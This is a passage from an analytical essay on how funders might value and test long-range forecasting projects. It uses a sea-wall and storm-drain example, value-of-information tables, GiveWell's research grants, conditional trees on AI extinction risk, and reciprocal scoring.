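Scenario planners usually give readers several futures to keep them from fixing on one. The experiments that Phadnis and colleagues reviewed had mixed results on whether this makes people less confident. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. In a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, psychology students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their fifty-year forecasts than a control group.

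The port experts' average confidence in their judgments was 81% both before and after several scenarios, even though they had changed 69% of those judgments. This is hard to interpret because nobody knows whether their confidence was too high to begin with. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. The students also thought they had made better decisions, but people are poor judges of that.

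More scenarios may not always help. La Fontaine (2014) argues in *The Means to Reach Further* that considering several futures may not loosen people's attachment to the one they already expect, and may even strengthen it. Planners commonly assume that it does loosen this attachment. La Fontaine bases his argument on a review of psychological research on how people imagine the future, not on a new test of scenario planning.

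Scenarios are meant to reduce overconfidence in a single future, but Philip Tetlock found that they can also make people overestimate the chances of many outcomes, good and bad. In tests described in his 2005 book, political experts who worked through detailed scenarios tended to raise the probability of each one, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually made better forecasts, were the most affected, apparently because they could see how almost anything might happen.

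Asking for probabilities at least exposes this error. If someone gives each of five mutually exclusive futures a 30% chance, the total is 150%, which is impossible. Dividing every figure by 1.5 brings the total to 100%, but it assumes that the person exaggerated all five by the same factor. A planner who never asks for probabilities will not notice the mistake, although the scenarios may still influence the decision.

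Tversky and Kahneman found that the wording of a question can also help. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the larger figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made that mistake. Asking about one country's future this way is harder, but a planner can still ask in how many of 100 similar cases an invasion would come first.

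### A trial for long-range work

A trial that could settle the question for long-range forecasting would need a decision that many organisations face, that lasts for decades, and that outsiders can put a price on. The size of a town's storm drains would be suitable. It could work like this:

1. Each town writes down what it intends to build before it sees any new information.
2. The researchers divide the towns at random into three groups. One gets only a simple baseline, such as the rainfall record and an extension of its trend. Another also gets a long-range forecast with probabilities, and the last gets the baseline and a set of scenarios. All three spend the same time in workshops, so that nobody credits the forecast with the benefits of a day's careful thought.
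3. The researchers record who used the material and what each town built.
4. After 10, 20 and 30 years, engineers who don't know which group a town was in work out what its original plan and its actual drains would each have cost in the weather that occurred.

The sea wall example shows why so few researchers go on to measure results. Suppose many towns face the same choice of walls, each with its own independent chance of high seas, and some get the forecast that is right 70% of the time. Twenty towns with the forecast and twenty without it would almost always be enough to show that it changes choices. Researchers would need about 850 towns in each group to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual significance level, that it lowers costs. With fewer towns, a few very expensive floods could hide the average saving of 2.1 million.

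Recording each town's original plan makes the trial much more practical. If engineers can estimate the costs of both the planned wall and the actual wall under the same sea conditions, about 310 towns with the forecast would be enough. The researchers would still need a comparison group, because some towns would have changed their plans without the forecast.

A bigger obstacle is that neighbouring towns face the same sea. If 310 towns on one coast all follow the same projection, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the organisers will learn little about how well such projections do in general. Burlig and colleagues had this problem because their trial covered only one monsoon. The organisers would have to include many regions, and preferably other subjects such as water demand and school places, so that one lucky forecast could not decide the outcome.

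While they wait, researchers could run a quicker test using past decisions. They could give planners the information that a town had in 1990, with the names removed, and show some of them a forecast from that time. Because the researchers already know what happened next, they could work out within months what the planners' choices would have cost. They would have to pick the old forecasts by a fixed rule to avoid favouring those that later became famous. Planners might still recognise a town or rely on what they know about the past 30 years, and they would be spending imaginary money, so a good result would help justify the longer trial but would not fully replace it.

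The organisers could also end the longer trial early if the first few dozen towns build exactly the drains they had planned. Forecasts that didn't change the drains can't have improved them, so there would be no need to wait until the 2050s to observe the weather.

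## How a funder could price a long-range forecasting project

Until someone runs such a trial, funders have to choose between projects on rough estimates. They can at least write the estimates down and see which ones matter most. For each decision that a project might improve, the funder multiplies the chance that the decision maker will use the work by the value of the information if they do. It then adds up the results and subtracts the expected harm and the cost:

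$$\text{Net value}=\sum_i p_i V_i-H-C$$

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that the work affects decision *i*, *Vᵢ* is the value of the information for that decision, *H* is the expected harm and *C* is the cost. *pᵢ* should not count people who would have found equally good information anyway. Harm needs its own term because some people will misread the forecast or trust it too much.

### Twenty-four towns

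Suppose a research group wants 5 million to forecast sea level along a coast where every town must choose between a low wall and a high one. At 70% accuracy, the forecast is worth 2.1 million to a town that uses it. If each town has a 10% chance of using it, the expected gain is 0.21 million per town, so the project needs 24 towns to break even, although only two or three of them are likely to use the forecast.

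| Case | Gain per town that uses it (millions) | Chance of use | Towns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.1 | 10% | 24 |
| Use doubles | 2.1 | 20% | 12 |
| Forecast is right 80% of the time | 3.9 | 10% | 13 |
| Forecast may be much worse than claimed | 1.4 | 10% | 36 |
| Towns can extend their walls, but half of all warnings come too late | 1.2 | 10% | 42 |
| Towns can extend their walls, and warnings always come in time | 0 | Any | No number is enough |

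Doubling the use of the forecast helps about as much as raising its accuracy from 70% to 80%. It is probably also easier, because a research group can hire someone to visit town engineers, while nobody knows how to make a fifty-year forecast ten points more accurate.

In the fourth case, the forecast could do harm because there is a one-in-four chance that it is right only 55% of the time while everyone believes the figure is 70%. A town that followed it would then lose 0.6 million on average, which lowers the expected gain to about 1.4 million. In the last case, towns can adjust so cheaply that the forecast never changes what they build, so adding more towns would not make the project worth funding.

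### What the money would have done elsewhere

The funder also has to count the benefit it could get by spending the money elsewhere. If each million spent elsewhere would bring 3 million of benefit, the forecast would need 72 towns instead of 24 to be worth funding.

GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, made 18 grants totalling about $39 million in 2025 to inform its later funding decisions. *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown's slides about GiveWell's research grants, gives an example of how to value one. In it, a $2 million study has a 30% chance of leading GiveWell to move $10 million a year, for ten years, to a better programme. The old programme does 10 times as much good as giving the money to poor people in cash, and the new one does 11 times as much.

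The move would add as much good each year as $10 million in cash gifts, or $3 million after allowing for the 30% chance. Over ten years that comes to $30 million, which is 15 times the study's $2 million cost. Spending the same $2 million on the old programme would have done as much good as $20 million in cash gifts, so the study is only one and a half times as good as the alternative.

Delay can remove that advantage. In a worksheet for another study, GiveWell discounts future benefits by 4% a year. At that rate the $30 million falls to about $24 million, or to about $20 million if the benefits began five years later, which is no more than the old programme. A forecast for decisions made in the 2040s loses far more of its value. GiveWell also allows for uncertainty about the alternative, which might do 8, 10 or 12 times as much good as cash, depending on how much money GiveWell raises.

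GiveWell has an advantage over most forecasting groups because it controls the money that the research is meant to move. A group that hopes to influence a ministry has to assume a much lower chance that its research will be used, but it may reach money that is doing less good to begin with. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that modest improvements by less effective funders can compete with work for the best ones. Moving $5 million from a programme as good as cash transfers to one three times as good gains as much as moving the $10 million in Brown's example.

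### Public goods and named decisions

No town would pay 5 million for a forecast that is worth 2.1 million to it. Ten towns that were certain to use it would gain 21 million together, but if the group is going to publish the forecast, each town does best by letting the others pay. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and people who haven't paid are hard to exclude. Markets supply too little of such goods, which is one reason governments pay for weather services. A philanthropist could fund a forecast of the coast in 2070 for the same reason.

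Publishing a forecast also lets people use it for decisions that nobody foresaw. A railway company might consult the coastal forecast before moving a line inland, even though the researchers had considered only its use for planning sea walls. A funder that counts only the decisions listed in the application will undervalue the project.

Both arguments are reasons a useful forecast might go unfunded, but neither is evidence that a particular forecast is useful. For example, a report that nobody reads costs just as little to copy. Small benefits to many people are especially easy to invent. If a forecast improved 10,000 house purchases by 500 each, it would repay its cost of 5 million. But no survey of house prices could detect a gain that small, and the applicant could just as easily have claimed 50 instead of 500.

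A funder could instead ask which specific decisions the forecast will inform before paying for it. A town that has to choose a sea wall by next March can tell the forecasters that it needs to know whether the chance of high seas is above 37.5%. The forecasters can then skip work that would refine their estimate without moving it across that threshold. The funder can also check in April what the town chose.

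Naming the decision can also keep readers from misreading conditional forecasts. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, which sells AI-generated forecasts, gives an example. Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar disaster caused by AI at 62% if American lawmakers paused the training of the most advanced systems in 2026, and at 8% if they didn't. In the model's reasoning, lawmakers would probably order a pause only after some great shock, and the shock would account for the damage, so the gap does not mean that a pause would cause disasters.

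FutureSearch thinks forecasters can avoid this problem if they work for one specific decision-maker who supplies the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. It has a product to sell, and its evidence is its own observations rather than a controlled test. But the conditions are sensible, and a town about to build a sea wall meets them even though the sea level it is worried about may be fifty years away.

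A strict rule that counted only named decisions would favour organisations that already have plans and staff to fill in forms. A fairer rule would require the expected benefit to named decisions to cover most of the project's cost, and would give limited credit for other decisions based on the funder's past grants. If earlier projects had one unexpected user for every four named ones, the funder could add a quarter to the expected benefit. Few funders seem to keep records of unexpected users, but it would be cheap to start.

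### Small chances of enormous gains

Suppose the coastal group adds that its forecast has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost 100 billion. That chance is worth 10 million, twice the price of the project, so the towns would hardly affect the funder's decision. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth 1 million. A funder could not learn from any record of past forecasts which figure is closer.

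A calculation of this kind may settle little, as one medical grant shows. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* puts the benefit of a tuberculosis trial at $54 billion, valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000. The trial would cost $320,000, so a 1 in 169,000 chance of that benefit would be enough to justify the cost. Open Philanthropy adds that the calculation would also have to include further trials and the cost of introducing the treatment.

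Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts would save a massive number of lives in expectation, even if the gains were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. They may be right, but the same argument can be made for other projects that aim to reduce these risks.

A funder can list such claims on a separate line and work out the lowest probability at which it would pay for the project. For the coastal disaster, that probability is 1 in 20,000. The applicants should then explain how their forecast would prevent the disaster and why they think the chance is higher than that.

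### Conditional trees

A funder can't check a forecast for 2100 before deciding whether to renew a grant, but the forecasters can say in advance which earlier events would change their minds. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of near-term questions whose answers indicate which scenario is unfolding. This works only if the answers help distinguish between scenarios, and the answers to many questions that look relevant do not.

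McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding better ones for the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how much each would raise or lower the probability of a distant outcome. In this study the outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The procedure was as follows:

1. Interviewers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and 3 superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction.
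2. The interviewees proposed events, at dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change their probability substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening.
3. Staff turned the proposals into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the answers.
4. Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute. The team used their answers, together with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to choose a short list.
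5. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on the list. They estimated how likely the event was and what probability of extinction they would give if it happened. Eleven experts answered some of the same questions.

The team scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove. In symbols,

$$\text{Score}=1-\frac{P(c)\,H(U\mid c)+P(\text{not }c)\,H(U\mid \text{not }c)}{H(U)}$$

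where *U* is the distant outcome, *c* is the nearer event and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for someone who is sure and highest for someone who says 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 10% chance. Another event has a 20% chance of happening, and the forecast would rise to 30% if it happened and fall to 5% if it didn't. The question of whether that event will happen scores about 14%. A question about an event that would raise the forecast to 90%, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, scores about 0.5%.

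McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular ones about AI from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than every popular question. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, and the difference was statistically significant. Among later questions, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

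The comparison favored the new questions, because most of them had already been selected for being informative, partly using answers from the same eight people, while the website questions had been selected only for popularity. The scores were also low. The superforecasters' best question for 2030, about AI systems that cut large numbers of people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement, would remove 3.6% of their uncertainty. The experts' scores averaged 0.6% for the 2030 questions and 5.9% for the 2050–2070 questions, so they expected to learn little before the middle of the century.

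The score also measures changes in belief, not better decisions. An answer that raises the estimated chance of high seas from 30% to 34% is informative, but the town still builds the low wall. To price a question, a funder would have to ask what someone would do differently after each possible answer.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes a lot of work and that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts. Several forecasters first gave answers that contradicted one another. The researchers suggest asking the forecasters again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known, to see whether they change their forecasts as much as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative questions and the extinction question.

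### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters also need a reason to work hard on a question that won't be resolved in their lifetimes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The organisers divide people with good records into two teams that cannot communicate, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the obvious answer to give is their best guess at the truth.

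But forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer without doing serious work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If the other two know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, only 500 million is stable.

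In a randomised test, 1,284 people forecast ten things, such as the oil price and Covid-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for being close to the real outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group's prizes did not depend on accuracy. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group's. When the researchers scored the full range of each person's estimates, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse.

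The superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the panel had an incentive to be accurate. No panel would have that incentive for a question about 2100. The test therefore shows that people will work to match a good target, but not that a panel would provide one for long-range questions.

In the other study, which had no such target, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order for 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined estimate for that year without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. Teams with similar training and the same news can therefore agree closely and still make large errors.

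The method's main weakness is that it can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance, but expects the other team to say 10%, earns most by saying 10%. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance.

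Karger and colleagues think large teams reduce the problem of private knowledge. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them will miss it is only 0.5%. Expertise is harder to find than an article, so a reward for matching generalists would have discouraged Tetlock's nuclear weapons specialists from using what they knew.

Later theory has not removed the difficulty. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market that can reward honest forecasts even if the outcome is never known, but it needs a large pool of informed people who start from the same beliefs. People who disagree about the distant future rarely share the same starting beliefs. *Evidence Markets* (2026) adds that the guarantees behind such methods do not straightforwardly apply when the same people both trade and check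 the evidence.

Reciprocal scoring may therefore be a reasonable way to pay forecasters, but a funder should not treat a good reciprocal score as evidence of accuracy. To assess accuracy, the funder needs forecasts on questions that have since been resolved.

### What else 5 million could buy

The coastal funder could spend its money on short-range warnings, on monitoring that makes the warnings earlier, or on helping towns to build walls they can extend. For a single town, before subtracting what the funder pays, the options compare like this:

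| Purchase | Expected cost to the town (millions) | Saving (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22 | 0 |
| Long-range forecast, right 70% of the time | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| Short-range warnings, with an ordinary wall | 22 | 0 |
| Stronger foundations, without warnings | 25 | −3 |
| Foundations, with warnings in time for half of all high seas | 21.1 | 0.9 |
| Foundations, with warnings always in time | 17.2 | 4.8 |

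Foundations and warnings are worth the money only if the town has both. Together they are better value than the long-range forecast if warnings arrive in time for more than about 65% of high seas, ignoring false alarms. Each additional ten percentage points saves the town another 0.78 million, so monitoring that achieved this improvement would be worth that much to the town.

If warnings always came in time and a tenth of the towns used them, a 5 million warning system would need 11 towns to break even, fewer than half as many as the long-range forecast. But the funder also has to count running costs, and maintaining a few instruments for fifty years at 0.2 million a year costs about 5.1 million in today's money at 3% interest. The long-range forecast is the better purchase when construction takes longer than any warning could allow, as it may for a new Thames Barrier.

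### What an application should answer

A funder could ask every applicant for a page of estimates, with a range for each figure, in answer to these questions:

- Who will use the forecast, for which decision, and by what date?
- What would they choose without it, and what result would change their choice?
- How often have similar people acted on similar work?
- How much would the better choice save, and how much of that could they save by adjusting later?
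- How accurate have forecasts of this kind been at this lead time, compared with a simple baseline?
- Who would lose, and how much, if the forecast were wrong or people trusted it too much?
- Does the project still break even without unnamed users and very unlikely gains?
- Which events in the next five years would make the applicants change their forecast, and by how much?
- What would the same money achieve if it paid for monitoring, short-range forecasts or more flexible plans?
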